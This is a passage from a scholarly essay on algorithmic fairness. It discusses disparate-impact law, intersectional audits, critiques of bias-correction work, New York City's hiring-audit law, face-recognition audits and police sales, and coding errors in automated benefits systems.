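American courts do, however, recognise discrimination without a bad actor. Under disparate-impact doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that excludes one group much more often than another, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Until 1965, the company had confined black workers to one of its five departments, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other. When it dropped that policy, it began requiring a high-school diploma and satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests for the other departments. The Court held unanimously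 that requirements that excluded black workers at a much higher rate than white workers were illegal unless they were related to job performance. Freeman considered *Griggs* the closest the Court had come to the victim's perspective.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. If an employer's software accepts 50% of white applicants and 30% of black applicants, the second rate is 60% of the first. The employer may then have to justify using the software, even if the applicants don't show that a programmer was prejudiced.

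The doctrine answers Hoffmann's point about fault, at least in employment, but it answers the point about causation less well because applicants usually still have to identify the practice that excluded them. It also leaves the employer's goal unchallenged. Freeman observed that the Court in *Griggs* assumed selection by merit can work and only required employers to make it work. An employer can therefore defend a test that few black applicants pass by showing that it predicts performance, much as the economist in Kasy's promotion example defended the algorithm by pointing to profits.

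Discrimination claims are harder to win under the Constitution than under a statute. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., had failed an entrance test four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that this disparity did not violate the Constitution without evidence that officials had intended it. A defendant who makes such a claim about a tool like COMPAS must also prove intent, which is the requirement of fault that Freeman criticised.

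### One axis at a time

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw developed the idea of intersectionality partly by studying black women's lawsuits over discrimination at work. Courts compared these women with black men to test for racial discrimination, and with white women to test for sex discrimination. An employer that treated black men and white women well could therefore win even if it treated black women badly.

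The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues showed how the same gap can arise in software. Suppose that black men, black women, white men and white women are equal in number, and that a program accepts only the black men and white women.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Audits by race and by sex can both find no disparity even when a program rejects every black woman and every white man. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found a real disparity between such subgroups in 2018, when they tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender. In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), a critique of subgroup measures, the philosopher Youjin Kong reports that the programs made errors on at most 0.3% of white men and on 21% to 35% of black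 women.

The technical response is to audit combinations of protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues check a very large number of subgroups, and *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018), by James Foulds and colleagues, requires similar chances of an outcome for people with every combination. Either method would detect the pattern in the table. Hoffmann calls Kearns and colleagues' approach an improvement but denies that it captures Crenshaw's point. Crenshaw showed that the courts' categories left black women unprotected, whereas an auditor normally accepts a system's categories and counts people within them.

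Kong describes a case in which counting fails for this reason. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a design scholar who is nonbinary, has written about airport scanners whose operators must select "male" or "female". Whichever button the operator presses, the scanner is likely to mark part of Costanza-Chock's body as anomalous. An auditor cannot compare false-alarm rates for nonbinary travellers if the system has no category for them.

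Combining attributes also produces very small subgroups. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion combinations, most of which would contain almost nobody. Even a few attributes can leave a subgroup so small that one decision changes the result. Suppose the most successful group has an acceptance rate of 40% and a subgroup has ten applicants. If three of them are accepted, the subgroup's rate is 75% of the highest rate, and the employer fails the four-fifths rule. One more acceptance would make the rates equal, and the employer would pass.

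Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that standard audits raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in larger ones. He proposes statistical tests that adjust to a group's size and indicate when there is too little data to draw a conclusion. Auditors who use these tests are less likely to overstate their findings, but they still cannot reassure people in a group too small to test. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* treats this problem as moral as well as statistical. Kearns and colleagues check only subgroups with enough data. Kong objects that a group may be rare in the records because institutions have excluded it.

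Subgroup measures therefore answer the narrower part of Hoffmann's criticism, and scholars sympathetic to that criticism do not want to discard them. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) reviews 30 papers on AI fairness that cite scholarship on intersectionality. Most reduce intersectionality to measures over subgroups, and those that mention power mostly confine it to the process of building AI. Ovalle and colleagues still "do not reject subgroup fairness outright", and Kong calls it a step forward.

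Dividing people into finer subgroups also does not answer Hoffmann's complaint that researchers study disadvantage and neglect advantage. An auditor typically treats the most successful group's results as normal and asks how far other groups fall short, without having to explain why the system suits the successful group so well. In Kasy's example, an auditor would ask why the algorithm marked down Lakisha and Jamal for their family duties. Someone studying advantage would also ask about the colleagues whose relatives take on such duties for them, and about the company's preference for people who can work at any hour. Hoffmann's own example of this neglect is a well-known 1996 article on bias in computer systems by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. It opens with airline-reservation software that systematically favoured one airline, but the rest is about disadvantage.

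People with money and time can also keep an advantage when error rates are equal, because they are better able to contest a wrong decision. Suppose that an agency's software wrongly flags 200 of 1,000 innocent people in a richer group and 200 of 1,000 in a poorer one. If 60% of those flagged in the richer group succeed on appeal but only 20% in the poorer group do, 80 people in the richer group and 160 in the poorer group still suffer the consequences. An auditor who measured final outcomes, as Kasy and Abebe recommend, would find this disparity, but one who checked only the software would miss it.

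### What equal shares leave out

Most work on algorithmic discrimination concerns who gets a job, a loan, a university place or their liberty. Hoffmann, following the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, objects that justice also concerns who holds decision-making power and whose way of living everyone else treats as normal, not only how such goods are distributed. One of her examples is a building without wheelchair access, where an employer could offer a wheelchair user a job on the same terms as anyone else and the person would still be unable to take it.

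Distributing goods equally can also fail to address harms to people's dignity and social standing. Hoffmann cites the information scholar Safiya Noble, who searched Google for "black girls" and got mostly pornographic websites. Google later changed the results, but Hoffmann argues that corporate apologies and even financial compensation "ring hollow" after an attack on someone's dignity. The example shows that software can do harm without misallocating anything. It is less useful for judging decisions about hiring or bail, because a search engine does not decide whether to give the user something.

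Narayanan describes employers that require applicants to answer preset questions on video for software to assess, or to play a game that measures how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Narayanan argues that making people perform for a machine demeans them even if the results show no disparity by race or gender. Employers mostly use these tools for lower-paid work, such as jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. Fairness measures usually cover one system at a time, so they do not capture this difference between jobs.

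Some objections to a distribution are requests for a different one. Kong imagines a philosophy department that receives applications from 30 white men and three black women. Software that accepts a third of each group would admit ten men and one woman. Kong argues that these equal acceptance rates preserve the imbalance in a field that has long been hostile to black women, and that the department might do better to admit two or all three of the women. Admitting more women would still be a way of distributing places. The balloon game is a harder case for the distributive view, because spreading demeaning treatment evenly would not make it acceptable.

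Hoffmann also argues that concentrating on rights, opportunities and resources has not worked for the worst-off groups, citing mass incarceration and growing racial wealth gaps in the United States. But these problems might have been worse without civil-rights law, and Hoffmann accepts that attention to such goods can help.

The law's practical advantage is that it gives people claims they can enforce. Narayanan, who is otherwise critical of the fairness movement, credits public scrutiny and actual or threatened legal action with several improvements. Facebook changed its system for targeting advertisements, Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and British police altered a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. *Race-Aware Algorithms* adds that the law leaves developers room to act, because many efforts to remove features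 that cause bias count as preventing discrimination rather than "reverse discrimination".

These are good reasons to keep using anti-discrimination law, but the law still does not cover applicants who object that an employer demeans everyone alike. Courts can also narrow the claims people already have. Freeman, in *Antidiscrimination Law*, described the Supreme Court's 1989 decisions as the greatest setback to civil rights in a single term since the nineteenth century.

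### When inclusion strengthens the institution

Companies often respond to evidence of bias by promising to include the people their products served badly. In *Terms of inclusion*, Hoffmann (2020) argues that including these people can increase the companies' power over them. She builds on the legal scholar Dean Spade's concept of "administrative violence", the harm governments do through laws and records that sort people by race, gender, ability or national origin. Spade argues that administrators help create the categories they appear only to record.

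Hoffmann extends the concept to private companies under the name "data violence". Her historical examples show why being counted does not always benefit people. The United States conducted special censuses of the Choctaw, Creek and Eastern Cherokee peoples before forcing them from their land, and officials used census data to help intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War. More complete records would have made these operations easier.

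Her modern examples include face recognition. After Buolamwini and Gebru published their results, IBM released a large collection of face images balanced by skin tone, gender and age. In another case, low-paid workers secretly photographed homeless people and students to make a training set more diverse. Such data may reduce errors, but it also makes more people recognisable to whoever uses the software.

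The dating app Tinder is a less obvious case. After reports that other users were harassing transgender people, the company added more gender options and advertised the change as a move towards "a more inclusive community". Hoffmann argues that this left transgender users to manage their own safety while Tinder gained praise, more detailed data and some protection from regulators. The company also continued to decide which identities to include in its menus, and users had to accept its terms or leave.

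Hoffmann chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how often inclusion has this effect. She calls her reading "open-ended and provocative" and allows that finer controls can reduce harm to individual users. IBM's case complicates the pattern because the company's investment in more inclusive data did not commit it permanently to face recognition. While Hoffmann was revising the article, IBM announced that it would stop working on the technology.

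The argument only partly supports a claim about legitimacy. Hoffmann uses "legitimating power" to mean a company's power to decide whose identity counts. Using that power may also make the company seem more legitimate, but neither effect establishes whether it is entitled to make decisions about people. A claim that an institution lacks that right needs a further premise about what would confer it, and neither of Hoffmann's articles supplies one.

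Hoffmann argues that fairness work can leave hierarchies intact and that inclusion can strengthen the institutions at the top. She also sides with scholars who call for refusing or prohibiting some technologies. Later writers asked more directly whether institutions should use particular systems at all, as Narayanan did with COMPAS. Kong asked what a tool for predicting reoffending is for, and whether it could serve rehabilitation instead of imprisonment. In *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) propose ten guidelines for designing, assessing and deploying algorithms, and conclude that in some cases it may be right not to deploy the system.

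## Does correcting bias distract from whether to build the system?

In 2018, a year before Hoffmann's article on fairness, Powles and Nissenbaum made the harsher accusation, in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, that work on bias keeps people from asking whether a system should exist. Nissenbaum had co-written the 1996 article on biased computer systems that Hoffmann discusses. The 2018 essay accepts that bias is real but objects to treating it as a problem for engineers to solve.

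### Bias as a diversion

One of the essay's objections is that bias is a social problem, so correcting it inside the software hides its causes. Suppose a résumé screener marks women down because a company's managers have rarely promoted women. An engineer can raise the women's scores, but the same managers will still decide who gets promoted.

A second objection is that correcting bias can harm the people it is meant to help. Powles and Nissenbaum describe a face-recognition system that works poorly on women of colour because the training data contains few of them. Adding more of their faces corrects the errors but makes these women "more machine readable", the danger that Hoffmann later saw in more inclusive data. How much this matters depends on the use. If the police are going to use the system anyway, better accuracy may spare a black woman a wrongful arrest. But it harms her if correct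 identification is itself the danger, as it might be at a protest, or if the police would not have bought a less accurate system.

The essay takes its title from the objection that companies benefit from the debate about bias. Companies often present the spread of AI as unstoppable, and according to Powles and Nissenbaum, admitting to bias then works as a "strategic concession". Bias is treated as one of the harms, like job losses and safety hazards, that society has to manage in return for innovation. Since no technical method can remove a social problem completely, there is always more work to do, and companies can present each improvement as a victory even if it only changes who gets hurt. Meanwhile nobody asks, "Should we be building these systems at all?"

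This argument can hold even if everyone involved is sincere, since an engineer could care deeply about bias and still help to make a system look inevitable. But it depends on the factual claim that people who debate bias would otherwise have debated whether to build the system, which the essay asserts more than it demonstrates.

### A fair way to kill old people

In *A Mulching Proposal*, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) made a related point through satire. They write as consultants to Logan-Nolan Industries, an invented company that turns old people into food. Its algorithm searches social-media and communications data for people with few social ties, and a vision system picks out those who look older than 60. Drones then collect them for processing. Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company asks the consultants to make it fair, accountable and transparent, the three standards the field's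 main conference is named after.

The consultants begin with a bias audit of 900 images, covering six racial groups and five gender categories. They find the algorithm selects white cisgender (non-transgender) men far more often than anyone else. The company responds as many real companies have, by collecting data on 3,000 more people, mainly from the groups it had neglected. The results for five of the thirty groups show the effect.

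| Share selected for killing | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| Black cisgender women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| Latino cisgender men | 16.9% | 56.9% |
| White non-binary people | 1.1% | 41.2% |
| Native American trans women | 0.8% | 48.8% |

The consultants call the new results far fairer, but the share of people killed rises in every group except white cisgender men, for whom it stays the same. The simple average of the thirty groups' rates goes from 9% to 50%. The corrected results also fall short of the four-fifths rule, because 43.1% of Latino cisgender men survive compared with 58.8% of white non-binary people, a ratio of 73%. The company could meet the rule by killing more people from the groups it selects least.

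The other two standards are just as easy to meet. For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and relatives have 30 days after the killing to appeal. For transparency, it lists the variables behind the decision, including how many birthday cards the person received from relatives.

The satire is a reductio ad absurdum: it refutes an assumption by deriving something absurd from it. If fairness, accountability and transparency were enough to make an algorithm ethical, the improved system would be ethical. But the improved system still commits mass murder, so they are not enough. The example of the court that jails every defendant already showed that equal treatment alone is not enough. Keyes and colleagues extend the point to procedures and to the auditors, whose help gives the company "the stamp of scientific approval".

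A defender of the three standards could reply that ten seconds in front of a drone is not real accountability. That is partly right, but the company still passes, or could pass, the fairness audit by ordinary methods. A better reply is that few researchers think an audit is sufficient. The satire mostly refutes a view that people imply by omission rather than one they defend. It also cannot show that any real system is illegitimate. Everyone knows that killing old people for food is wrong, but people disagree about risk scores and hiring software, so each of those needs its own argument.

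A satire also cannot show what fairness work does in practice. Critics often treat three separate claims about its effects as one: that it takes attention from other questions, that it lends approval to whoever deploys the system, and that it delays deeper reform. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, an audit that few people hear about might help a vendor win a contract without distracting any campaigners.

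### Where the attention went

Narayanan, who belonged to the movement for years, has offered an explanation of why bias attracted so much attention. He describes co-writing the movement's main textbook as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He sees the movement as an advocacy coalition, a group held together more by shared beliefs than by material interests. Its members believed that technology should serve justice as well as profit. They could have campaigned for many things because of that belief, but fairness was a cause that suited almost all the members.

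The focus on bias gave computer scientists a well-defined technical problem. It gave legal scholars new puzzles under established discrimination law, while a campaign to reform hiring itself would have given them less to do. Journalists found that readers react more readily to discrimination than to a missing appeals procedure. Fairness also seemed to offer advocates a way around the deadlock in American politics over redistribution, because they could present their demands as enforcing existing law. Companies found talk of bias less threatening than calls for systemic reform, and relabelled it "responsible AI".

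Narayanan thinks fair machine learning only appeared to offer a way around politics. In 2016, reporters found that Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in certain neighbourhoods, and that the share of white residents who could get it was more than double the share of black residents. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Somebody still has to decide how far a retailer should make up for centuries of segregation, and almost any answer has a fairness definition to support it. He thinks the public should settle such questions through democratic politics, and that the fair machine learning movement mostly avoided the work of persuading the public.

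This explains why researchers concentrated on bias, but not what they would have done otherwise. The best evidence that other concerns lost out is Narayanan's observation that campaigners have found it much harder to win explanations and appeals for individuals than to get statistical disparities fixed. But he attributes the difference to the staff that appeals require, since saving on staff is a major reason for automating. Agencies might therefore have resisted appeals just as strongly without any research on bias.

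The total attention people give to algorithmic systems can also grow. Narayanan recalls that the idea that algorithms can be biased went from a fringe view to a near-consensus within a few years, as each investigation created demand for more. Without the stories about bias, many readers might have ignored these systems entirely.

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019), Abebe, Barocas and colleagues argue that computing can serve people who want fundamental change, and they describe four ways it might do so. They accept the criticism that technical work often treats an unjust status quo as fixed, and they reject the idea that technology can solve injustice by itself.

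They call one of these roles synecdoche, after the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018) is mainly about how the United States treats poor people, but it probably reached more readers as a book about algorithms. It describes a Los Angeles system that ranks homeless people for scarce housing. Ranking people more carefully does not add housing, but seeing the ranking can make the shortage harder to ignore. The city's 2016 homelessness strategy drew on the system, and more funding for low-income housing followed.

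Another role, which Abebe and colleagues call formalising, is to make institutions state what they want. A judge can speak loosely about "risk", but a developer has to choose what the tool will predict. Some pretrial tools predict missed court dates, which often result from a lack of transport or confusion about the time. The law at a bail hearing is concerned with the narrower and more serious risk that the defendant will flee or violently hurt someone. Once the tool's target is written down, defence lawyers can point out that it differs from the legal one. More than a hundred civil-rights organisations have either opposed such tools in their current form or raised serious concerns about them, which suggests that years of argument about bias did not stop people from questioning whether to use the tools.

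Computing can also help measure a problem (the diagnostic role) or show that a proposed system cannot work (rebuttal). When the US immigration agency ICE planned an algorithm to predict whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society, a group of computing scholars wrote that no computational method could reliably measure such a trait. ICE later abandoned the plan. The proofs that fairness criteria conflict are also rebuttals. They give reason to doubt risk scores in general, and they came from the research that critics call a distraction.

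If critics object that a system doesn't work, its maker can answer by improving it, which supports Powles and Nissenbaum's argument that correcting bias distracts from whether to build the system. Abebe and colleagues quote the sociologist Kevin Haggerty, who noticed this problem in campaigns against surveillance cameras. When critics complained that a technology didn't work, he wondered "if they would be thrilled if it did." The programmer Nabil Hassein similarly distinguished making face recognition equally accurate for every race from restricting its use by the police. Greater accuracy would not answer an objection to police surveillance itself.

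The claim about attention is therefore convincing for the research field, where bias plainly came first, but much weaker for public debate, where stories about bias seem to have brought new people to the subject.

### What a bias audit certifies

The evidence that audits lend approval to the systems they examine is stronger, and most of it comes from hiring. Vendors of screening software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, which reassures employers worried about discrimination claims. Narayanan objects that the audits don't test validity, meaning whether a high score predicts good performance at work. As far as he knows, no vendor has allowed an independent test of it.

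The few outside tests have gone badly. Reporters at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested Retorio, which assesses applicants from video. It gave the same performance a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face. Narayanan has called such products "elaborate random number generators".

A random number generator would do well in a bias audit. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job and the software accepts or rejects each of them by a simulated coin toss. On average it accepts 300 men and 200 women, or 50% of each group. The ratio between the two rates is 1, the best possible result, although the software uses no information about the applicants. Disparate-impact law also misses useless tests if they exclude every group at the same rate, because nobody then has grounds to make the employer justify the test.

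Narayanan suspects that many employers don't care whether the software works, because ordinary interviews are poor predictors too and software is cheaper. He calls fairness in this setting "a bandage for a bandage" because the audit covers up the flaws of software that itself covers up a broken hiring process.

Measurement can encourage this even when nobody intends to mislead. Abebe and colleagues note that regulators meant the four-fifths rule as a warning sign of discrimination, but some practitioners now treat it as a target and overlook other kinds of bias. Vendors' advertising shows that they expect audits to increase trust in their products, but none of this evidence shows how many employers or applicants trust a product more because of an audit.

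### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires bias audits of software that scores or classifies candidates for jobs or promotions and substantially assists or replaces human discretion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city about the tool.

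The auditor uses the four-fifths rule's method to compare selection rates by sex, by racial or ethnic category, and by combinations of the two. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the software, although discrimination law still applies. The audit does not have to cover age, disability or validity. The notice must tell candidates how to request a different selection process, but the city's rules do not oblige the employer to provide one, even to a candidate who objects to being judged by software at all.

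Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, less than 5% in each case. Few of the missing reports are clearly violations, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and an outsider cannot check this.

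Nearly all the audits that employers did publish reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may treat groups that evenly, but employers with bad results also have a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, so the public may be seeing mostly the good results. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller also found the city's enforcement weak. The responsible city agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

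The law's record partly supports the critics. It shows that a government can build a whole system of oversight around disparities without asking whether the software works or whether employers should use it. But so few employers published an audit that the record does not show that audits gave many of them undeserved credit. Better enforcement would reduce the number of missing reports, but the reports would still cover only disparities.

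### Gender Shades and sales to the police

The strongest evidence against the diversion argument comes from face analysis, the example that Powles and Nissenbaum chose. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. They used photographs of members of parliament, balanced by gender and skin type. They sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly two months later. Naming several competitors at once gave each a reason not to be the last to respond.

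All three released new versions within seven months. The table gives the difference in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups each product served worst and best. In August 2018, every product served darker-skinned women worst and lighter-skinned men best. Amazon and the smaller company Kairos were not part of the original study.

| Product | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
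| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

The public test evidently led companies to reduce errors. It could not guarantee that their face recognition was fair, because guessing a person's gender is a different task from identifying them. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that, depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

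So far, events fit the essay's prediction fairly well. Companies responded to a finding of bias by building better classifiers, and IBM assembled its balanced collection of faces from Flickr photographs whose subjects had never agreed to such a use. IBM also reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it counted only the answers to which its software assigned more than 99% confidence. The rate was 17% in a retest that counted every answer.

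But campaigners used the same findings to demand limits on the technology rather than better software. Amazon shareholders cited *Gender Shades* when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to the police. In a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon's product, Rekognition, wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mug shots. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says audits of this kind, including ProPublica's, were pivotal in galvanising advocacy about the harms of AI.

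In June 2020, IBM told Congress that it would stop selling face-recognition technology. Days later, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its technology, as Fortune (2020) reported. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police departments until a federal law regulated it. Companies that had spent two years discussing error rates were now deciding whether to supply the systems.

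The audits were only one cause, and perhaps not the main one. The announcements came at the height of the protests over a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd in May. By then, Amazon had known about its product's errors for well over a year and had disputed the tests. Most likely, the protests created the pressure, while the audits had already given campaigners a specific product to object to and evidence to cite.

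The halts have lasted, but they are narrower than the announcements suggested. In 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The May 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, still contain it. It covers only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. The same terms set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations, such as requiring a trained person to examine the evidence before taking any action that could affect someone's civil liberties. These conditions would be pointless if the moratorium applied to every agency.

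The boundaries of Amazon's promise about police use of Rekognition have caused disputes. After the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon said in a statement carried by Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation, since the product has many features unrelated to faces. A former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold the technology to police in the United Kingdom. Amazon maintains that it has kept its promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

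Police can also get the technology elsewhere. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI never joined the halt, and in June 2026 ICE was planning to give its own face-recognition tool to thousands of police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). The case shows that research on bias can lead to a decision not to supply a system. But the halt did not end police face recognition, and a company that stops sales voluntarily can resume them.

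### Whether improvement delays reform

The claim that fairness work delays reform is the most serious of the three because, if true, it means that well-meant improvements do harm in the long run. Abebe and colleagues give the plausible example of a university that equalises its offers across demographic groups. This change might become a substitute for the slower and more difficult work of improving high schools in poor neighbourhoods.

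Narayanan does not endorse the claim, though he has good reason to find it attractive. He writes that many scholars assert or imply that small improvements forestall larger ones, but that "this is hard to test empirically". He finds it unclear whether the push for fairness in fields such as hiring merely fails to reduce injustice or makes it worse.

Testing the claim would require knowing what would have happened without the improvement. One could compare cities that required bias audits with similar cities that did not, and see which later restricted the software. But a city that passed an audit law was probably already more worried about the software, so it might be more likely to restrict it later for that reason alone. Local Law 144 also covers only one city, where most employers published no audit.

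Face recognition offers a little evidence against the claim that correcting bias delays restrictions. Microsoft had almost eliminated the gap in its gender classifier by August 2018, but still declined to sell face recognition to the police in 2020. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019, after the main products in the study had improved. If fixing a disparity reliably reduced the pressure for restrictions, neither should have happened so soon. A critic could answer that stronger restrictions would have come earlier if the companies had fixed nothing, and no available evidence rules that out.

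The voluntary halts might have delayed a law. Amazon said in 2020 that a one-year pause might give Congress enough time to write appropriate rules. More than six years later, members of Congress were still trying. Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, reported that they had revived a bill that would require explicit authorisation for federal biometric systems. The companies' restraint may have made legislation seem less urgent, or Congress might have failed to act anyway.

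## What automation removes from rule-based decisions

A clean bias audit may not be enough to entitle an institution to use an algorithm on people. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, proposes what else is needed. It opens with three people who object to automated decisions, though none complains that another group got better treatment. A student gets a perfect score for a creative essay, then learns that a computer graded it. A court's software rates a defendant likely to miss a hearing because similar people missed theirs, although this defendant intends to come. A social media company locks out a user for breaking its rules, but won't give details or hear an appeal.

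### Bureaucracies rather than minds

Barocas and colleagues think algorithms should be compared with bureaucracies rather than with individual people. Defenders of algorithms often compare them with individuals, saying that a judge can't fully explain a hunch either and that a model may well be less biased than the judge. But one person seldom settles a hiring, credit or admissions decision alone. A bureaucracy usually makes it, using written rules and several officials with set roles. Bureaucracies developed partly to restrain the whims of individual officials, and many added protections for the people they judge: rules fixed in advance, stated reasons, and a chance to challenge a decision and correct the record.

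The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg writes that decision systems require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". The difficulty of understanding people therefore does not justify using software that gives no reasons.

Barocas and colleagues recognise that bureaucracies can be as capricious as individuals and more dehumanising. Their argument is strongest where the protections existed before automation. If an employer never explained its rejections, applicants lose little when it starts using software to reject them.

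### Two senses of "arbitrary"

These protections guard against arbitrary decisions. The textbook uses a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because officials apply the rules inconsistently, so two people with identical cases get different answers. It can also be arbitrary because the rule has no good reason behind it, as when a coach picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes. Software that applies a fixed rule removes the inconsistency, but it can still apply a bad rule.

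American law generally requires the government to have a rational basis for its rules but leaves private firms mostly free to make bad decisions. Barocas and colleagues think employers and lenders still owe applicants good reasons, because applicants have so much at stake. Creel and Hellman disagree. A lender with a poor credit test loses money, but they think it has no general duty to applicants to pursue its own profit efficiently. In their view, the lender wrongs a creditworthy applicant it rejects only if it also does something else wrong, such as discriminating or breaking a promise.

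Automated decisions raise a concern about scale. Suppose a quirk in its training data leads a hiring program to mark down everyone who went to a particular college. If one employer uses the program, those graduates can apply elsewhere. If most employers use it, the graduates lose access to much of the job market. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification. A rule with no good reason behind it doesn't provide one, and even a rule that predicts well may not. A bias audit could miss the problem, since a program can have equal error rates across groups and still make its errors about the same individuals at every employer.

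Creel and Hellman propose adding randomness. Several models are often about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose one model wrongly rejects a qualified applicant called Alice and another wrongly rejects Juan. If every employer uses the first model, Alice never gets an interview. If the vendor chooses between the two models at random for each application, accuracy stays the same, and the chance that Alice is rejected five times in a row falls to 1 in 32.

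Creel later helped to test the worry on real decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, and pymetrics trained its models to pick out people who played like an employer's current staff. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, about 3% would have got none, given the average rejection rate of 42%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is also more than chance would produce.

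However, when the researchers had 495 models score a sample of 939 applicants, every applicant passed at least 52 of them. Repeated rejection also doesn't prove that the models were wrong. An accurate test would keep rejecting people who were unsuited to the work, and the study did not measure whether the games predict performance. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) focuses instead on which candidates ultimately get jobs. A vacancy that one applicant loses usually goes to another, so shared screening may affect who is hired more than how many people are hired, though this doesn't help an applicant who keeps being rejected.

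### Turning written rules into code

Barocas and colleagues sort automation into three kinds according to where the rules come from. In the simplest kind, programmers take rules that officials have already written, such as the conditions for a benefit, and translate them into software. This makes decisions consistent, because the software applies the same rules to everyone.

Programmers can make mistakes when they translate legal rules into code. Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. The system denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. It also cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. Programmers are constantly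 tempted to simplify the rules. Federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions, so a programmer could easily code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

Citron considers these errors more serious than ordinary bugs because they bypass two sets of legal safeguards. When an American agency makes a general rule, it normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments. When it decides one person's case, it has to give notice and an opportunity to be heard. A programmer who miscodes a rule has in effect made a new one without public comment. The people it affects may get a hearing, but hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. Courts also weigh the cost of any extra safeguard against its benefits, and paying an expert to examine the system looks too expensive in one person's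 case, even if the correction would help thousands. Citron therefore wants agencies to check their systems rather than rely so heavily on individual appeals.

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled and elderly people received. In the assessment's field for foot problems, an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. A nurse with the power to set the hours could have taken the amputation into account, but the software could use only the information its fields allowed.

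According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas who fought the system, about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. Their lawsuit revealed that a contractor had miscoded cerebral palsy and installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes. Individual appeals had not exposed these errors. Kevin De Liban, one of the lawyers, counted only nine successes in 196 appeals. Tech Policy Press' *automation and the fight for care* adds that even a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged, so the next person has to fight the same problem.

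These failures involved no machine learning, which Barocas and colleagues point out is true of this kind of automation in general. Human officials also misread rules, but one official's misreading affects only that official's cases.

### Imitating human judgement

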